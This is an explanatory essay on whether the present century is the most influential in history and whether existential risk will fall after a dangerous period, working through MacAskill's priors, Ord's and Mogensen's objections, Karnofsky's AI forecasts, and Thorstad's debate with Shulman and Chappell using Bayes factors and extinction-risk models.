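If people could one day make civilization almost perfectly safe, the generations before that point would matter enormously, because civilization could still be lost in their time. Many longtermists believe the present generation is in this position. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill guessed that many of those he knew put the chance that this is the most influential century above 30 percent. His own estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent, so he was at least 99 percent sure it was some other century. He called the range made-up and unstable. Most of his confidence comes from his prior, the probability he assigns before considering any evidence about the present.

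MacAskill defines one time as more influential than another if a longtermist would rather give an extra unit of resources to a like-minded person living in the first time than in the second, provided that the person spends it directly instead of investing it. Influence therefore depends on what people know as well as on what is at stake. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of history but had no way of knowing it would not count as influential. The definition matters in practice because altruists may do better to save their money and pass it on if a later century will be more influential.

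This century would be exceptional if either of two views of the future is correct. The first, called the time of perils hypothesis, is that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The second is that a new technology, such as advanced AI, will soon let whoever controls it lock in their values for the rest of history.

### One century out of a million

MacAskill took the end of time to be a trillion years away, when the last stars form, and gave civilization a 0.01 percent chance of lasting that long, which implies an expected future of at least a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is one in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if only the first tenth of that future is considered. In March 2020 he restated the prior as 1/*n* if civilization lasts *n* centuries. He is then testing the claim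 that both this century is the most influential and an enormous future follows it.

His later paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), counts people instead of centuries. It relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which people start by reasoning as if they were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live. By this rule, a Scot's prior for being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If 100 trillion people will ever live, the prior for being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

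Raising a credence from one in a million to 10 percent changes the odds from 1:999,999 to 1:9, which takes a Bayes factor of about 110,000. MacAskill notes that a randomized trial that just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that statisticians call 100 decisive. The case for either view of the future consists of informal arguments, and he doubts that these can be thousands of times stronger as evidence than a good trial. The evidence in Xu's everyday examples can be that strong, but it relies on direct reports.

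MacAskill also considers false alarms. If people in one of the past 100 centuries had strong-seeming but mistaken evidence that theirs was the most influential time, such evidence appears by mistake about 1 percent of the time. Its Bayes factor is then at most 100, so it can raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000. He thinks one century is a conservative count, given the founding of the world religions, the Reformation and two world wars. The Qin statesman Li Si told his ruler that it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages" to conquer the rival lords.

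Raising a credence from one in a million to 10 percent would require a false-alarm rate below one in 110,000 centuries. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so no historical record could show that people are that reliable. But this limit applies to a general sense of living at a decisive moment, and today's evidence is more specific because it includes weapons that might kill everyone, which Li Si did not have. Past centuries contain few false alarms of that kind, but future centuries may contain many, and nearly all the centuries that could be the most influential are in the future.

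### A prior that favours early periods

In the comments on MacAskill's post, Toby Ord agreed that the evidence probably could not overcome such a low prior, but he rejected the prior. He thinks the prior should decrease along a range that has no clear end, instead of staying level up to an arbitrary stopping point. Early events can also rule out later ones, since humanity can go extinct only once.

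Ord's proposal uses Laplace's rule of succession, the same rule that gives 92 percent after ten successes. It treats every value of the unknown chance as equally likely beforehand, so after *n* periods without a pivotal event, the probability of one in the next period is

1/(*n* + 2)

Ord prefers a version called the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1 and results in 1/(2*n* + 2). After 2,000 centuries, the two formulas give 1 in 2,002 and 1 in 4,002. He then measures time in lives instead of years, because populations were tiny for most of history. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he treats the next century as a twentieth of human history and gets a prior of about 5 or 2.5 percent, depending on the formula.

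| How the prior is set | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| Uniform over a million centuries | 1 in a million | about 110,000 |
| Uniform over the first 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 |
| Jeffreys, counted in centuries | 1 in 4,002 | about 440 |
| Laplace, counted in centuries | 1 in 2,002 | about 220 |
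| Jeffreys, counted in lives | 2.5 percent | about 4 |
| Laplace, counted in lives | 5 percent | about 2 |

MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule would have given the first person who ever lived a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. In a population known to contain only three people, the rule gives a total probability of 3/4 that one of them is the most influential, although one of them must be. The result also depends on whether the count starts with *Homo sapiens*, with farming or with computers. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where nobody knows how many people will follow or where an early event prevents later ones, and not for strength or beauty. He added that the uniform prior "proves too much", because extinction or a permanent lock-in of values within the next century would make this century a strong candidate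 for the most influential, so the prior seems to make both almost impossible before anyone looks at the risks.

In his paper, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal "a red herring". He agrees that early people are more likely to be influential, but thinks the reasons for this should count as evidence and not go into the prior.

Ord concedes a more serious problem with using Laplace's rule. Counted in centuries, the rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the pivotal event would not have happened yet. Suppose that someone, before taking history into account, gives Laplace's rule a credence of 1 percent and the uniform prior 99 percent. After 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event, their credence in Laplace's rule should be about 1 in 200,000, so the rule will add almost nothing to their estimate of the chance of one this century. Another commenter argued that the uniform prior would have made it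 very unlikely that people would reach the Moon so early in a long history, while priors like Ord's would have made it very unlikely that they would take so long.

### Short futures and early people

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Andreas Mogensen objects to how MacAskill's argument treats uncertainty about the length of the future. If the number of remaining centuries *N* is uncertain, the prior that this one is the most influential of them is the average of 1/*N*, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average *N*. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that it is the first of a million. Dividing 1 by the average *N* gives about 1 in 900,000. Averaging 1/*N* gives just over 10 percent, because if this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential of those that remain.

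In Mogensen's example, there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. MacAskill had calculated one in a million trillion for a future with a trillion trillion people.

MacAskill could reply that nearly all of Mogensen's figure comes from short futures, while his own claim requires a vast one. Mogensen thinks that a claim with this requirement is no longer about the "hinge of history". The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who feared that humanity might not survive its most dangerous period. If living at the hinge of history implied that humanity would survive, anyone who knew they were living then would see no urgency in preventing extinction. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* future population is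 vast, which makes the prior no longer tiny. This seems closer to what longtermists mean, since they want to know whether their efforts could make the difference between a short future and a long one.

Buck Shlegeris, in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020), argues that the surprising thing is being alive so early. If humanity has a vast future, the first 100 billion people are a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. He estimates that roughly a tenth of those 100 billion are alive today, so living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion. People who find it incredible that we live at the most influential time should therefore find it almost as incredible that humanity is at the beginning of a long history. Shlegeris thinks that MacAskill's argument mostly supports the conclusion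 that there is no vast future, or that we live in a simulation.

Shlegeris also calculated the extinction risk implied by MacAskill's original post. If civilization has a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years and this century is typical, the risk of extinction this century is about one in a billion. Hardly anyone who has studied nuclear weapons would accept that figure. Shlegeris acknowledges that MacAskill's correction removed this implication.

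MacAskill also gives an argument that does not depend on the prior. People in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, and could not have known how to help the far future, so a longtermist would want them to pass their resources on to us. If knowledge keeps growing, we should pass on our resources too. Mogensen replies that people in 1600 were probably bad at investing for the future as well as at helping it directly. If both abilities have improved at the same rate, the trend gives no reason to save. He also notes that the argument assumes we are more influential than everyone before us. Among the 100 billion people who have lived so far, the prior for being one of the million most influential is 1 in 100,000. MacAskill accepts that claim about the past on informal evidence, so he can't think that informal evidence is always too weak to overcome a tiny prior. But historians can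 examine 1600 in a way that nobody can examine the future.

### Karnofsky's burdens of proof

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had to answer a similar objection when he proposed that this might be the most important century. He put the probability of AI that could automate scientific research at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He considered two further steps at least 50 percent likely each, and so estimated a 15 to 30 percent chance that this century is the most important in one sense or another. Many people react that such a claim is too wild to accept without extremely good arguments. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky writes that he first reacted the same way, and he examines several priors that might justify the reaction.

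One prior comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on the definition. If the future is as long as the past, the prior that any one century is the most influential is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky then narrows the question to which century will launch a stable civilization across the galaxy. A 10 percent chance that this happens within the next 100 centuries works out to about 1 in 1,000 for each. He says that his own estimate is still about 100 times as high, so he still bears a burden of proof. In odds, his estimate is about 180 to 430 times as high.

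The burden is much lighter if the prior is based on how long people have been trying to build such AI. A report by Open Philanthropy used only the time and effort people had invested in general AI and their lack of success by 2021. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor needed to move from the report's best guess to Karnofsky's estimate.

| Year | Report's best guess | Karnofsky's estimate | Bayes factor |
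|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8 percent | more than 10 percent | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13 percent | about 50 percent | about 7 |
| 2100 | 20 percent | about 67 percent | about 8 |

The report's lowest figure for 2100 was 5 percent, which would require a factor of 38. These factors are small partly because they concern an easier claim, since AI could automate science this century without making this the most important century.

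Karnofsky sees no reason for a massive burden of proof in either economic history or the record of AI forecasts. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, so a jump to 30 percent or more looks abnormal, and he says this makes him particularly sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and one model of that longer record projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warns against putting much weight on the dates. He also considers the complaint that enthusiasts have always said such AI was imminent. A review of past forecasts found that expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

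Karnofsky concludes that well-researched estimates can be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork. He also complains more generally that many of these objections would apply in any century. Some people will presumably live in the most important one, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. This complaint is too strong, because the future winner of a lottery is right to be almost sure of losing before the draw. But she can change her mind when she sees the winning number. The complaint therefore does apply to a prior so low that no evidence people could realistically obtain would overcome it.

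### Whether a uniform prior is neutral

The essayist Freddie deBoer made a popular version of the uniform argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* in 2024. He supposes that humans will exist for 300,000 years, so a long life of 100 years covers 1/3,000 of that time. He thinks it almost certain that nobody will look back on the 2020s, or on the first half of this century, as a key turning point. Scott Alexander quotes the calculation in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* and rejects it. The figure of 1 in 3,000 is right only if history has a single turning point, equally likely to fall in any year. With ten turning points, the chance that at least one falls within a 100-year life is about 1 in 300. Counting people instead of years would raise the chance much further.

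MacAskill defends his suspicion with an analogy to cards, which works like Daniel's trick coin. If a supposedly shuffled deck comes out in perfect sequence, the observer should suspect that nobody shuffled it. He argues that people who seem to live at the most influential time should likewise suspect their own reasoning. The analogy also helps his opponents, because someone who sees the cards come out in sequence usually concludes that the deck was in order, not that they misread the cards. The equivalent conclusion about history is that influence follows a pattern, perhaps because a small civilization on one planet is easier to destroy or steer than a vast one spread across the stars.

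The self-sampling assumption is a reasonable starting point for someone who has no idea when they live. But people know that if the future is long, they live early, so they need to estimate the probability that influence peaks this early. A uniform prior over a million centuries implies 99 percent confidence that the peak does not fall in the first 10,000 centuries, and 99.8 percent confidence that it does not fall in the first 2,000. These near certainties about the course of history need as much support as any others.

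MacAskill's own paper suggests a higher prior. He considers today's rapid growth the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential, because such growth cannot last. If the economy grew by just 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill accepts that anyone who sees at least a 10 percent chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should also see at least a 10 percent chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is 1 in 1,000 for each, a thousand times the prior he began with. Karnofsky reached the same number by a different method. One commenter on MacAskill's original post combined several simple patterns of influence over time and gave 2 percent to the next ten centuries, or about 0.2 percent each.

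With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a credence of 10 percent requires a Bayes factor of about 110 instead of 110,000. Someone who thinks the specific arguments about AI and other dangers justify a factor of 10 will end up at about 1 percent, the top of MacAskill's range. A factor of 200 would put them at about 17 percent, near the bottom of Karnofsky's.

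## Whether extinction risk will fall after a dangerous period

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks much of the case for longtermism depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall permanently. Surviving one dangerous century does people little good if every later century is just as dangerous. In 2022 he called the hypothesis "probably false". His critics reply that a claim can be probably false and still be worth acting on, so the dispute is now about how close to zero one's credence in the hypothesis should be.

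### The value of one safer century

The argument starts from a model that Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, humanity has the same chance *r* of going extinct in each century, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

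At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth 4 centuries like this one, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1 percent. Thorstad uses 20 percent to represent the view he calls pessimism. Ord estimates the existential risk by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by then.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves all later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If it survives, it gets the value of this century plus an expected *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* from later ones, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

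*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

and the level of risk has dropped out. Halving a risk of 20 percent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the survivors can expect only 5 centuries, including this one. Halving a risk of 2 percent adds only 1 point, but the survivors can expect 50 centuries. Both gains come to half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth just one century. Thorstad adds that an action which lowers the risk by a trillionth may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

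Most of the other assumptions that could help pessimists would help optimists more. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20 percent, and half a century if it is 2 percent. Even cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century forever gains only five-ninths of a century. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, also lets the value of a century grow over time. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth gains 4.5 centuries at today's value, while cutting a 0.02 percent risk by a tenth gains 5 million.

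But constant risk is a strong assumption. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity has a more than 99 percent chance of going extinct within 2,100 years. Lower rates also lead to near certainty before long. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, uses an example from the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, which allowed for a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, but a 99.3 percent chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Anyone who believes the risk will stay constant is therefore nearly certain about the far future, and needs a reason to expect that the risk will never fall. Thorstad himself uses the constant rate to work out what pessimists would have to add to it.

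### A dangerous period that ends

What they have to add, he concludes, is the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to *q* for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* now gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than *fv*. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period and by the value of the safe future. For example, if the danger lasts two centuries at 20 percent each, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving it. The chance of surviving both centuries rises by four-fifths of that, or 1.6 points. If the risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the safe future is worth 999 centuries, and the gain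 is about 16 centuries.

The table gives the gain in centuries for other cases. The first three rows are Thorstad's. The last row uses the same formula with a yearly risk of one in a billion.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
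| 0.01 percent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 160,000 | 82,000 | 27,000 | 2,900 | 3.7 |

The gain is very large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend a great deal on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

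### Wisdom, wealth and space

Pessimists usually think the risk is high because people have invented technologies that could kill everyone. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers three reasons to expect it to fall instead. He leaves out a fourth, that advanced AI could end the danger, because the questions it raises are too difficult to address in one paper.

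The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and that the danger would last until its wisdom caught up. Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow so much, or how it would make the risk thousands of times smaller. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that voters may reject a government much more patient than they are, and that the effect of unity would be limited. A country with 5 percent of the world's people bears only 5 percent of the harm from extinction, so a united humanity would have 20 times as much reason to prevent it. (He says that many countries are that large, but only India and China are. For the United States, with about 4 percent, the factor is about 24.) This limits how much more people would care about the risk, but the risk itself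 could fall by more or less than that factor, because twenty times the effort might halve one danger and nearly eliminate another.

The economic argument comes from a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Some economists think that countries pollute more as they first become rich and less once they are richer still, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner's model extends this to existential risk, which it sets at

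δ × *C*^ε / *H*^β

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and the other letters are constants. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions this drives the risk towards zero fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

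Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has several doubts. Pessimists mostly fear new technology, but in the model the danger comes from consumption, and the results may not hold if it comes from technology instead. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that the world spends the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay. These doubts weaken one argument that the risk will fall, but they are not much evidence that it will stay high, except perhaps for the last one.

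Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, so removing it would hardly change his total risk estimate of one in six. Thorstad thinks that people who could design a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth could probably also get it to Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be better protected, because nothing can travel between them faster than light. But he expects such settlements to take many millennia, too long to end the dangerous period soon.

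The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries, which rules out a risk anywhere near 20 percent per century for most of that time, so anyone who thinks the risk is that high now must believe it has jumped. If such jumps are rare, the risk may well stay at its new level for a long time. But a brief rise is not obviously more surprising than a permanent one, because both begin with the same jump.

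### Shulman's case for lasting safety

Carl Shulman (2022) expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He gives his reasons briefly in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, a reply to someone who had discounted the future to allow for existential risk. He argues that wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and that cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would stop diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could use advanced technology to survive its effects on the climate. Local production would let industry recover from disruption, and colonies in space would survive a disaster elsewhere. AI systems with the right goals would block threats from those with the wrong ones.

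Shulman's last reason is the most important for the very long run. Advanced technology could keep a policy in place indefinitely, for example by having AI police enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He thinks the world will probably keep changing until it reaches some stable arrangement, and then stay that way.

Extinction is stable too, so the outcome depends on whether extinction or safety comes first. Suppose that in each century humanity has a 20 percent chance of going extinct and a 1 percent chance of reaching lasting safety. It then reaches safety first with probability 1/21, or nearly 5 percent. To be 99 percent sure that humanity will never reach safety, someone who accepts the 20 percent figure must put the chance of reaching it below about 0.2 percent per century. To be 99.9999 percent sure, they must put it below 1 in 5 million. These figures assume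 that safety lasts once reached, which it would not if some serious extinction risk cannot be reduced.

Shulman gives humanity a better than even chance of reaching such a robust state. He says his opponent's argument requires "99%+++ credence" that humanity never will, which he finds quite implausible. He also cites Weitzman's result that the lowest plausible rate eventually dominates a mixture of rates.

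Shulman gives each reason only a sentence or so, and none of them shows that defences will improve faster than weapons. His case also relies partly on AI, which Thorstad's paper leaves out. So Shulman could be right that the risk will fall even if Thorstad is right that wisdom, wealth and space are not enough.

### One percent of a very large number

In October 2025 the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that Thorstad's conclusion would not follow even if the hypothesis were probably false. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, applies Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point about flawed arguments to expected value. If a person has credence *c* in a model where an action gains *H*, and otherwise expects it to gain *L*, the expected gain is

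*cH* + (1 − *c*)*L*

If *H* is a million times *L*, a 1 percent credence in the high-stakes model makes the expected total about 10,000 times *L*, even with 99 percent credence in the low-stakes model. Chappell concludes that one credible high-stakes model is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, unless another scenario has equally high stakes in the opposite direction. To show that the expected stakes are low, a critic must therefore show that the most favourable model is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so".

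The logic is correct, but the result depends on how far the hypothesis says risk will fall. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century forever, cutting it by a tenth gains 0.1 centuries. A 1 percent credence that the risk will instead fall to 0.1 percent per century after two centuries raises the expected gain to only about 0.26 centuries. If the 1 percent credence is in a fall to 1 in 10 million per century, the expected gain is about 1,600 centuries. The credence in that larger fall would have to be below about 1 in 1.6 million before the hypothesis contributed less to the expected gain than the constant-risk model does. Chappell is therefore right that Thorstad's conclusion doesn't follow from the hypothesis being probably false. But a 1 percent credence that risk will fall by some amount doesn't establish Chappell's own conclusion.

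### The time of carols

Thorstad answered in December 2025 on his blog, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. The gambit is to give an implausible claim a probability such as 1 percent without new evidence, and then to argue that the stakes are large enough for even that probability to matter. He thinks the time of perils hypothesis was implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change that.

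Thorstad first objects that people can always invent more high-stakes scenarios. Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God, has a similar problem, since someone can always imagine another god who punishes believers. Thorstad's examples are a "time of carols", when everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols while tied up, and a "time of Carol", when a dictator of that name tortures all living beings for a very long time. People have to argue about how probable these scenarios are, since naming a cheerful scenario to balance each one would be pointless.

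Chappell replied in the comments that his exception for scenarios with opposite stakes already covered this, and that the time of carols is much less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter, TFD, thought Chappell still needed an assumption about all the other outcomes. For example, a bell curve centred on zero gives small probabilities to very large positive values, but its average is zero because the negative values cancel them. Chappell answered that a 1 percent chance of very high stakes counts as a high stake by itself, though other stakes might outweigh it.

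Thorstad's second objection is that strong claims about the far future are improbable by default. He says most such claims must have very low probabilities because competing claims cannot all be true. The versions of the hypothesis that give very high values require existential risk to be 10 to 20 percent this century, to drop by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and to stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it is obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1 percent, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

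That counting argument works for detailed scenarios, as it does for a stranger's name, but its strength depends on how finely people divide up the future. "Risk falls a long way and stays low" covers many detailed futures, and it does not have a million equally plausible alternatives. The number of claims it combines doesn't determine its probability either. Someone who already accepts that risk is high now needs three further probabilities, each conditional on the claims before it. If they are 20, 20 and 10 percent, the product is 0.4 percent. For the product to be 10⁻⁵, they must average about 2 percent, and for 10⁻¹⁵, about 1 in 100,000. Permanence is the hardest of the three to defend, since one long lapse in a billion years could cause extinction.

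The stakes can also be high even if today's risk is low. If the risk were 1 percent in each of the next two centuries and then fell to 1 in 10 million per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain about 9,900 centuries in expectation.

David Mathers, commenting on Thorstad's post, thought that Thorstad might be right to give the hypothesis an extremely low probability, though he suspected otherwise. But he gave four reasons why the time of carols is a poor comparison:

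- It is far more specific. Mathers compares "there will be cars on Mars in 2120" with the claim that there will be a humanoid crate-stacking robot there nicknamed Carol.
- Longtermists have argued for half of the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now. Nobody argues for the time of carols.
- People want to avoid dying in disasters, and may go on wanting that for millions of years, so they have a lasting reason to aim for low risk. Few people will ever want endless carols.
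- The time of carols sounds silly as soon as people hear it and the time of perils does not, and Mathers gives some weight to that reaction.

Mathers considers the third reason the most important, and it explains why a low-risk future should be more likely than one chosen at random. But people already want to survive, and they still face a 20 percent risk if pessimists are right. Wanting safety makes it more probable, but we can't infer from it whether the probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

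Thorstad's third objection is that small probabilities multiply. He describes a strategy of "shedding zeroes", in which each objection to longtermism removes a few powers of ten from its supposed advantage. Each time a longtermist answers "but there's a 1 percent chance", the advantage falls by a factor of 100. An expected gain of 160,000 centuries shrinks to 1,600 after one such answer, 16 after two and 0.16 after three. Thorstad allows that longtermists might be able to do this once, but doubts they can do it a dozen times. Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes that the doubts are independent, and it removes too many zeroes if one fact would settle several of them.

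### Priors and the duty to argue

Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said his post explained how expected value works, and the 1 percent was only an illustration for people with priors similar to his. He also denied that his side has to supply all the arguments. Reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible before anyone has argued for them, he argued, and treating one's own priors as the default is "just stacking the deck". Anyone who wants to change another person's mind, on either side, has to offer an argument. Chappell cited Shulman's list as a reasonable case for the hypothesis. He thought Thorstad was ruling out settlement around other stars within 2,000 years, and found that just as extreme.

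Chappell uses "burden of proof" to mean the duty to argue, while Thorstad mostly uses it to mean the evidence that a strong claim needs. They also start from different priors. Thorstad's demand for evidence applies to his own side too, since a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is itself a strong claim, with odds of a quadrillion to one against the hypothesis.

Thorstad did not claim to have shown anything like that. He explained that he leaves his personal probabilities out of academic papers because the arguments in them don't support a particular figure. If he concluded that the hypothesis had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, readers would rightly object. He calls the arguments for it inconclusive so that readers can decide how weak they are, and says that almost all his readers are more sceptical than he is. Mathers answered that an author can leave out a personal credence and still tell readers how low theirs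 must be for the argument to work. If "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000, Mathers would probably side with Chappell. At a credence of exactly 1 in 10,000, the strongest version in the table would still add 16 centuries to the expected gain.

### Risk that falls as 1/N

In a comment on Chappell's post, tobycrisford argued that hopeful people are overconfident too. In his example, a hopeful person gives the time of perils hypothesis 10 percent, while a sceptic gives it 10⁻²⁰, which sounds wildly overconfident. Both are then asked how likely humanity is to go extinct in the 50th century from now, if it survives until then. The sceptic can say 1 in 1,000, but the hopeful person has to give a tiny figure, because humanity can only have a long future if nearly every century in it is extremely safe. AGB had made a similar point about a million periods of 1,000 years.

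Chappell thought the hopeful person could also put the risk in the 50th century at 1 in 1,000 and let it halve in each century after that. The commenter replied that the risk in the 100th century would then be about 10⁻¹⁸, which again sounds overconfident.

The hopeful person's figure doesn't have to be so small at first. Suppose they give a 10 percent probability to the danger ending after two centuries, with a risk of 1 in 10 million per century from then on, and 90 percent to a permanent risk of 20 percent per century. If humanity survives until the 50th century, they should put the risk in that century at about 1 in 20,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the small remaining chance that the danger never ended and humanity survived by luck.

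Two days later the commenter withdrew the objection after realizing that the risk can fall much more slowly. Suppose that the risk in the *N*th century, if humanity has lasted until then, is about 1/*N*. The risk is then 1 in 50 for the 50th century and 1 in 50 million for the 50 millionth, and neither seems overconfident about a civilization that has already lasted so long. The chance of surviving *N* centuries falls as 1/*N*, and the chance that extinction comes in the *N*th century falls as 1/*N*². If a future of *N* centuries is worth at least *N* times *v*, each possible end date adds at least an amount proportional to 1/*N* to the expected value. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the expected value is infinite.

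This is AGB's doubling rule in another form. The rule that gives civilization only a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a billion years also gives it an infinite expected lifetime. But the expectation grows extremely slowly. For a civilization that is 10,000 years old, the expected age at extinction, counting no years beyond the billionth, is

10,000 × [1 + ln(1,000,000,000 / 10,000)] ≈ 125,000 years

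Counting up to ten billion years adds only about 23,000 years, and each further factor of ten adds the same. If the risk falls this way and only the first billion years count, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 1.2 centuries, which is more than the 0.1 centuries gained in the constant-risk model but not astronomical.

A small change in the rate makes an enormous difference. The table compares yearly risks that are all inversely proportional to civilization's age *t* in years.

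| Yearly risk at age *t* | Yearly risk now | Chance of reaching a billion years | Expected age, counted up to a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/*t* | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 20,000 years |
| 1/*t* | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 125,000 years |
| 1/(2*t*) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 316 | 6.3 million years |
| 1/(10*t*) | 1 in 100,000 | 32 percent | 350 million years |

Growth in the value of each century matters just as much. If that value grows in proportion to civilization's age, it offsets the falling chance of survival under the 1/*t* rule, and every future century adds as much to the expectation as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains about 10,000 centuries at today's value. So the commenter was right that a hopeful person doesn't need implausibly small extinction risks to get an infinite expectation. The size of the expectation over any period that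 people can plan for depends on how fast the risk falls and how valuable later centuries become, and the phrase "falls as 1/*N*" specifies neither.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some people doubt expected value itself when ever less likely futures make the expectation infinite. Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any ordinary benefit. Thorstad's post quotes an example from a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01 percent chance to the idea that 10⁵² happy people could live in the future. The expected number of people is then 10⁴⁸, so lowering existential risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would save 10²⁸ lives in expectation. If the argument also depended on a dozen further claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, the expected number of lives saved would still be 10,000.

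Opponents of fanaticism would ignore probabilities below some threshold. According to Thorstad, Condorcet recommended a threshold of about 10⁻⁵, Émile Borel 10⁻⁶, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that longtermists may not need to rely on such tiny probabilities. It isn't fanatical to wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. They consider it plausible that a billion dollars of careful spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI.

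Thorstad answers that the best outcomes also require other doubtful claims to be true. If the spending has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and the time of perils hypothesis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, the combined probability is 10⁻⁸, which is below the thresholds of Condorcet and Borel. Bringing it below Monton's would take four more independent claims, each with a 1 percent probability.

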